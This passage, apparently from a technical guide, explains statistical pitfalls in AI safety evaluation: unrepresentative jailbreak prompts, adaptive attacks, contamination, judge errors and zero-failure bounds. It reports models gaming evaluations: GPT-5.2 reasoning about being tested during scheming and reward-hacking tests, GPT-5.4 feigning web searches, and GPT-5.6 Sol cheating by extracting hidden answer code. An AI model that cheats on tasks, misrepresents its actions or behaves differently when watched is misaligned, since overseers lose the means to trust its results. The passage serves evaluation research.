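An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because *R* is 1 for every request in it. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the argument that error bars should therefore show the total error, not just the sampling error. Without outside information, an evaluator can still show how the estimated failure rate depends on the selection. An observed rate of 6% implies a true rate of 3.1% if failing requests were twice as likely to enter the test as others, and 11.3% if they were half as likely.

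### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Data from OpenAI show how much prompt selection can matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports two rates for GPT-5.4. One comes from "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other comes from ChatGPT conversations after the model's release.

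| Unsafe replies by GPT-5.4 | Per 100,000 hard prompts | Per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 |
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3,400 | 12 |
| Help with violent crime | 2,900 | 16 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 5 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 11 |

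The failure rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. The ranking of categories by failure rate also changes. In two categories, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts but did fail in real use.

Both columns are correct. The second includes many harmless conversations, so it depends on both how often people ask for something harmful and how often the model provides it. It is useful for estimating how many unsafe replies ChatGPT produces, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses when somebody asks for help with a crime.

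### Attackers who choose the worst prompt

Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to 1,000 of the million requests in a log and never to the others. A user who sends a random request from the log has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. An attacker who knows one of the 1,000 gets a harmful answer every time and can share the request with others.

An average failure rate limits how common bad prompts can be. If the average is 0.1%, at most 0.2% of requests can have a failure chance of 50% or more, because otherwise those requests alone would push the average above 0.1%. But an attacker needs only one such prompt, and it may not be in the log, since attackers can write things that no ordinary user would.

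The average is therefore a lower bound on the success of the best attack, and there is no matching upper bound. Similarly, *JailbreakBench* says that attacks developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one, so evaluators should use adaptive attacks, which an attacker tailors to the defence. The jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra targeted older models, so Astra's refusal rate on those prompts doesn't put an upper limit on how often attacks developed against Astra could succeed.

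Even crude searching can make a large difference. For example, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was much higher after a hundred attempts. An adaptive test gives a better idea of the danger, but its result still depends on the skill and budget of the attacker the evaluator used.

### Training on the test

Developers can train their models on public test sets. *JailbreakBench* includes a collection of successful jailbreaks and suggests using them as initial data for training models to resist attacks. This training is sensible, but afterwards the failure rate on those prompts doesn't estimate the rate on others. If a model fails on 6% of a wide class of attacks and its developer trains it to refuse 100 public examples, its failure rate on those examples falls to zero, while its rate on the rest of the class might hardly change. In Meng's formula, the training has made the correlation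 between selection and failure negative.

Contamination can also be accidental. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that a model has seen the items in training. Nearly half of JailbreakBench's requests come from older public sets. According to Beyer and colleagues, even leading developers with large private sets use public ones so that others can compare results.

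Repetitive prompts may add to the problem. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety in safety data helps explain why very simple jailbreaks work, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. A model that has learned to refuse one form of a request will do well on a test that uses the same form.

Outsiders can't easily measure the effect, because they don't know what a developer trained on. But they can write new prompts using the original procedure and check whether the failure rate is higher on those.

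### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect sample of prompts will give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured this risk for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others would oversee its work.

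| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Scheming means pursuing hidden aims, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The first column shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise tests when asked. It could often tell from the format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file named "solution.py". On the AIME questions, its recognition was almost perfect, but it hardly ever reasoned about being tested.

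The 26.80% depends heavily on the mix of tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the figure was 43.68%. In the other scheming tests it ranged from zero to 14%.

It is harder to establish whether recognizing a test changes the failure rate. An AI monitor rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and an experiment that varied only the signs that the model was being tested would be better evidence. But the ratings in the tests are high enough to make a low failure rate in an obvious test hard to interpret. Apollo Research treated its own results for GPT-6 Astra this way.

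OpenAI says that many of its traditional evaluations also use prompts from real traffic and avoid this problem.

### Random samples of real usage

A new model has no users before its release, so Williams and colleagues used conversations with the model before it:

1. They picked user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, and kept each conversation up to that message.
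2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. An AI judge labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each label became the forecast.
4. After the release, they used the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. Unlike the jailbreak sets, these conversations are a probability sample of a real population. The model also seemed to treat them like real use. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to its own past conversations, the test detector flagged 5.12% of them, close to the 5.38% for real use.

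The forecasts from replayed conversations were best at predicting large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the replayed conversations were correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

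For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replaying did better in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also gave better estimates than the hard prompts in six of nine categories, with a *p*-value of 0.047 for the overall difference. Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance but corrected errors after seeing the results, so they don't regard this difference as confirmed.

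Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even if the forecast was based on only three cases in 200,000 conversations, the upper end of a 95% interval would be about 4.4 per 100,000.

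To find the cause of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release period. The largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. In this case, a good sample of prompts was easier to obtain than a realistic test environment.

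This is even harder with agents, whose actions depend on files and outside services. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a detector comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

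Outside evaluators don't have a developer's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 conversations at random, which is a probability sample of WildChat but a convenience sample of ChatGPT's users in 2026. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others.

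Prompts may not need to be as representative for comparing models as for estimating a rate. When 11 models from several developers were ranked on WildChat and with Petri, Anthropic's tool for artificial test conversations, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality and common failures, and that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have scored OpenAI's models too favourably.

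### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI's sample covers only users who let the company use their data, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to choose one of the excluded options, so the sample misses some of the people most likely to misuse the models.

Suppose the exclusions remove half of the million requests in the log, leaving 40% of the failing requests but 51% of the others. The failure rate is then 4.8% among the remaining requests, compared with 6% in the whole log. The correlation between whether a request fails and whether it is kept is about −0.05. By Meng's formula, testing all 500,000 remaining requests would be only as accurate as testing a random sample of 400 from the whole log.

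Rare failures are likely to be missing as well. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for it. This works if the evaluator knows each conversation's relative chance of being sampled, but it can't find a failure that no past conversation would trigger.

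Usage also changes over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single model's period than between one model and the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this. Each forecast also covers only one reply, and a different answer from the new model may change the user's next message. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their four models were fairly similar, and they warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with very different abilities.

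Such a model would also attract new uses and new attackers, with requests that nobody had reason to send to the old one.

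## Correctness of the failure labels

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are all correct. But the evaluator may have defined failure badly, so that even a perfect judge would count the wrong responses, or the judge may misapply a good definition. The confidence interval does not account for either problem, and testing more prompts would not fix them.

### What counts as a failure

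A definition of failure can be precise and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a failure as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, and the resulting rate would be useless as a measure of safety.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not always reproduce the success rates that other researchers had published for their attacks, and they attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Depending on the study, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't explicitly refuse, if it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or if its answer fulfils the harmful request. A friendly but useless answer therefore counts as a success under the loosest definition but not under the strictest.

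Maple and colleagues score each response on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and on whether it gives practical help. In most categories, the top score on either scale makes the response a violation, so praising a crime counts even if the response doesn't explain how to commit it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who test jailbreaks for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, would not count such a response because they require specific, usable detail.

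The same labels can also give different rates, depending on whether partial successes count as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares judges on one set of 400 responses in which people had labelled each attack as failed, partially successful or successful. The paper counts partial successes as successes. An evaluator worried only about complete instructions would count only full successes and report a lower rate.

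### How judge errors change the rate

Once the definition is fixed, two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-failures that it labels as failures.

Suppose the true failure rate is *a*. Real failures make up a share *a* of the responses, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The other responses make up 1 − *a*, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

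expected observed rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail 50% of the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Responses labelled correctly | 80% | 80% |
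| Expected observed rate | 46% | 60% |

With 1,000 responses from each system, the simple formula would give intervals of about 43% to 49% and 57% to 63%. They don't overlap, and neither contains the true rate. A reader would conclude that System A is safer, when the only difference is how the judge labels the two systems' answers.

If TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the judge's error rates for System A, a true gap of ten points would appear as six. Equal error rates therefore shrink the observed difference, but they don't reverse it as long as TPR is higher than FPR.

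For a single system, the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate is too high, on average, when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above that point. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the point is about 9%, so a system that fails less often than that will, on average, look worse than it is.

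### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose this judge labels 100,000 responses from a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%. On average, it will produce these counts:

| | Responses | Labelled as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Other responses | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged responses are false alarms. The simple formula gives an interval of 1.02% to 1.15%. The large sample makes this interval very narrow, but it is centered on the wrong value.

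Readers can't detect the problem from the judge's accuracy, because it labels 99% of the responses correctly. A judge that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.9%, because only 0.1% of the responses are failures.

False alarms can also hide progress. If the developer halves the true failure rate to 0.05%, the observed rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%. A test with 100,000 responses from each version could easily miss that change.

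People could check the 1,089 flagged responses by hand and find the 90 real failures, which gives a rate of 0.09%, close to the true rate. The ten missed failures would remain among the 98,911 responses that the judge passed, and finding each one would take about 10,000 random checks.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges:

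1. People label a sample of responses, called the calibration set, and the judge labels the same responses.
2. The share of real failures that the judge flagged is the estimate of TPR. The share of the other responses that it flagged is the estimate of FPR.
3. The judge labels the test responses, which gives the observed rate.
4. The evaluator solves the equation for the observed rate to find *a*:

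corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the rare-failure example, this is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is exactly right. But the evaluator would have to know TPR and FPR exactly, and in practice both are estimates. With *n* test responses and a calibration set of *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ other responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

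[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where *q* is the observed rate. The first term is the usual chance error in the test, and the other two come from the calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states two conditions for this kind of large-sample result: the test and calibration samples must be independent, and TPR must differ from FPR.

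Suppose people labelled 100 failures and 1,000 harmless responses. The corrected rate of 0.1% then has a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be between zero and 0.8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of FPR. To reduce the margin to 0.1 points, people would need to label about 100,000 harmless responses, and with that much effort they could label the test responses directly instead.

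Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten responses of each type, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling effort between the types. In this example, nearly all of it should go to harmless responses.

The corrected rate also becomes negative whenever the observed rate is below the estimated FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often scientific reviews make similar points, replaces negative values with zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the FPR for one catalogue was estimated from only three human labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

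A corrected failure rate can be negative by chance when the calibration set is small, or because the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the test. In the MLCommons benchmark, the judge missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses in a set labelled by people. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses in any large test, even if the models never failed. But it flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The correction would turn these into failure rates of −59% and −42%.

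The calibration set consisted of 859 responses from 12 models to 15 jailbroken requests. The test used 264 requests and eight models. The judge evidently raised far fewer false alarms in the test, but the number is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, though they consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to one another. Relative grading requires the judge to make similar errors across models, and they acknowledge that its errors may vary.

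### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 responses and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%:

1. The judge labels all 10,000 responses and flags 18% of them.
2. People label a random sample of 500 and find 45 failures, or 9%.
3. The evaluator looks up the judge's labels for the same 500 and finds 80 flags, or 16%.
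4. Since the judge flagged fewer responses in the sample than overall, the sample probably contains slightly too few failures. The evaluator adjusts the human rate upwards:

estimate = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 9% + (18% − 16%) = 11%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses the *λ* that minimises the estimate's variance. Here that *λ* is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 10.0%. If the judge is no better than guessing, *λ* falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

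If the true rate is 10%, the 500 human labels alone have a margin of error of about 2.6 points. PPI++ reduces it to 2.1 points, which would otherwise take nearly 800 human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the same 500 labels has a margin of about 3.4 points, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that *Efficient Inference* also found PPI++ more precise for pass/fail labels.

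The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the human-labeled responses aren't a random sample of the responses being evaluated. Suppose people deliberately label 250 failures and 250 other responses, and the judge flags half of the 500. Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1 then gives 50% + (18% − 50%) = 18%, which is the judge's uncorrected rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 10%, because it needs only TPR and FPR from the human labels.

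Prediction-powered inference requires a human-labelled sample that represents the test responses, including their share of failures. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the sample to have a different share of failures, but requires the automated labels to have the same error rates in the sample as in the test responses. Both methods treat the human labels as correct.

### Error rates that differ between systems

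Reusing one calibration set for several models saves a lot of human labelling, but Fiedler shows how badly it can go wrong. He had AI judges mark two models' answers to questions with known solutions, so he could compare every estimate with the truth. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
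|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, one set per model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's, so the judge's error rates measured on one model didn't apply to the other. The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by TPR − FPR, and a small divisor magnifies any mismatch. Even PPI++, which correctly identified the better model, gave an interval that excluded the true value.

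Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have caught the problem in biology. In mathematics, the difference between the two models' values was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction put Gemma between 3.0 and 15.6 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. These tests measured correct answers, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to failure labels.

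The reliability of a judge in jailbreak tests also depends on which model's responses it labels. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several messages, compares labels from the safety classifier Llama Guard with human labels. The two agreed on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1-8B but only 77% from DeepSeek-7B. Corrected for chance, the agreement scores were 0.83 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

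The type of attack can also affect how accurate the labels are. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks add strings of gibberish to a request, which may confuse the model into producing nonsense that a judge mistakes for compliance. In one study they cite, the judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. Such an attack could get a high success rate because of the judge's errors.

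### Measured error on recent models

Timm and colleagues provide some of the few published error rates for judges of leading commercial models. Five experts labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts, which the researchers compared with the verdicts of their automated judge:

| Model | False alarms | Successful jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | None to find |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | None to find |
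| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 | 21 of 85 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 | 37 of 161 |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

Most of this judge's errors are missed successes. If its error rates were the same for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would appear to succeed about 76% of the time. For biology requests, where the judge missed a third of the successes, the figure would be 67%.

The judge's miss rates for Gemini and Grok are similar, which supports comparing those two. The sample contained no successful jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown. The leaderboard also ranks newer versions of three of these models, and the judge's error rates may be different for those versions.

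The human labels were not entirely reliable either. The judge and the first human label disagreed on 84 responses, and when reviewers relabelled these without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the judge on 18. They overturned all five successes first attributed to GPT-5.5, which removed the judge's apparent miss rate of 100% on that model. The reviewers didn't recheck the 516 responses on which the judge and the human agreed, so the review could only lower the measured error rates, and any mistakes that both made are still in the data.

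Mu compared six published judging methods on the same human labels, using the same underlying AI model for the five that need one. The responses came from older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. On 330 GPT-4o mini responses that were not refusals, the best method, JADES, had a false positive rate of 3.9%.

The method from JailbreakBench labelled 85.5% of those responses correctly. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 responses as successful attacks when people had found 73, a rate of 26% instead of 22%. The two rates are close because most of the mistakes cancelled out: 30 of the 85 flags were wrong, and the method missed 18 real successes. The mistakes would not cancel for a safer model. If none of the responses were real successes and the FPR stayed the same, the method would still report a rate of about 12%.

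### A scoring rule that outweighs chance error

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Although the time horizon is a task length rather than a failure rate, METR calculates it from labels of success and failure.

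GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
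| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts cheating as failure. The interval under that rule is wide, at 5 to 40 hours, but it contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for chance error under one scoring rule, but not for the choice of rule.

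Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, and counting it as success measures whether it gets the required result by any means. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on comparable attempts where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

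## Small samples, rare failures and zero counts

Even with correct labels and independent, well-chosen prompts, the usual 95% interval relies on an approximation. The approximation is good for 12 failures in 200 prompts and poor for one failure in 100. If a test produces no failures, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the test has not proved that the system never fails.

### What the central limit theorem contributes

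If the true rate is known, the standard error formula is exact for independent results at any sample size. Turning the standard error into a 95% interval relies on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem, which improves as the number of results grows.

A count of failures can't go below zero, so its distribution is lopsided when failures are rare. If a test produces 12 failures on average, zero is more than three standard deviations below the mean and the lopsidedness hardly matters. If it produces one failure on average, zero is only one standard deviation below the mean and occurs in about 37% of tests. The accuracy of the bell curve approximation therefore depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of prompts. The approximation is as poor for 10,000 prompts with a failure rate of 0.01% as for 100 prompts with a rate of 1%.

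The formula also uses the observed rate in place of the true one. When a sample happens to contain fewer failures than expected, both the estimate and the standard error are too small, so the interval is too low and too narrow. With zero failures, the standard error is √(0 × 1/*n*) = 0.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and many evaluators each draw 100 prompts. The 37% who see no failures report an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. Those who see one to five failures report intervals that contain it, although the lower limit is negative for counts of one to three. The "95%" intervals therefore contain the true rate only 63% of the time, and nearly all the misses make the system look safer than it is.

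### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but doesn't put the observed rate into the standard error. It contains every rate *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*. With *z* = 1.96, its two solutions are the limits:

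[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as the evaluator saw, and the upper limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The interval is frequentist and needs no prior, although both limits can be calculated from Beta distributions.

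The Bayesian beta-binomial interval needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

For a test with 50 prompts, the methods give these results:

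| Method | 2 failures in 50 | 0 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The three alternatives give nearly the same upper limit, which is the limit that matters most for safety. With two failures, their upper limits are about four percentage points higher than the usual formula's.

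Only Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, and its intervals are wider as a result. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can be lower at particular rates. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 0.35%, Wilson's coverage is only 84%, because even a single failure gives an interval that starts just above 0.35% and so excludes the true rate. Intervals that miss in this way overstate the failure rate, which is usually the less dangerous mistake in a safety test.

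The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it implies a 99% probability, before any testing, that the system fails more than 1% of the time. It is also why the Bayesian interval in the last column excludes zero even though the evaluator saw no failures.

### How the intervals performed in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated data for which they knew the true rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. Then they counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

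With 100 results, the usual "95%" interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their target coverage. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs even in small samples, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are easy to compute with standard software and do no worse than the usual formula in large samples.

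The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, so it understates the problem for systems that rarely fail. Only about 1% of the simulated systems had a failure rate below 1%, the range that matters for many safety tests. When all rates are equally likely, so are all counts from 0 to 100, so only about 2% of the data sets had no failures or nothing but failures. Those data sets produced zero-width intervals, which account for most of the shortfall in coverage. In a test of a model that rarely fails, a count of zero can be the most likely result.

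The comparison also favoured the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, though their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the usual formula.

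The sample size needed for the usual confidence interval formula to be safe depends on the context. For rare failures, even several hundred prompts may be too few. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a test with 500 prompts produces one failure on average.

### The rule of three

Suppose 300 independent tests produce no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. A one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean test falls to 5%. For *n* tests,

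(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

The logarithms are natural ones. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When *n* tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 tests. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance that its upper limit falls below the true rate, so that limit is higher, at about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% for 300 tests.

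The rule helps interpret zeros in published tables. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the upper limit on their shared rate would be 6.6%. That is more than twice the 2.9% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the zeros don't show that the five models were safer.

Dependence between prompts raises the limit. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests with ten wordings each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 81 and the limit is 3.6% instead of 1%. This correction is rough, and the evaluator has to take the correlation from another source because, when every result is a pass, the data contain no information about which prompts fail together. The clustered standard error is also zero. In clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only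 their Bayesian model for clustered data had correct coverage at all sizes. But with no failures, its result depends heavily on the prior for the correlation, and their choice of prior implies a median correlation of about 0.6.

A judge that misses failures has a similar effect. If it catches only 76% of them, 300 clean verdicts put the limit at 1.3%.

An evaluator needs about 3 million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. A single failure among them would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails on average once in ten million tests, a tenth of the target rate, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests.

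These numbers are feasible for short chat conversations but small compared with real use. OpenAI's deployment study analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If that many independent tests produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.3 per million. For a model that answers a billion messages a day, that rate would mean up to 2,300 failures a day.

### The precedent of aircraft software

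Engineers reached the same limit when they tried to prove software was safe enough to fly aircraft. A common target for the most critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, still required enormous amounts of testing. Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, all three fail together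 only once in a billion cases. But Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish independence by experiment at such low rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had also found evidence against independence in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million tests each, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

A developer who combines refusal training, an input filter and a monitor might multiply their miss rates to estimate how often a request gets past all three. This assumes that the three fail independently. A well-disguised request may get past all of them for the same reason, so the product may be too low.

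Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer with no strong prior beliefs who has seen a system run without failure for some period should expect only about a 50% chance that it will survive another period of the same length. For separate tests with a uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* tests are all clean after *n* clean ones is

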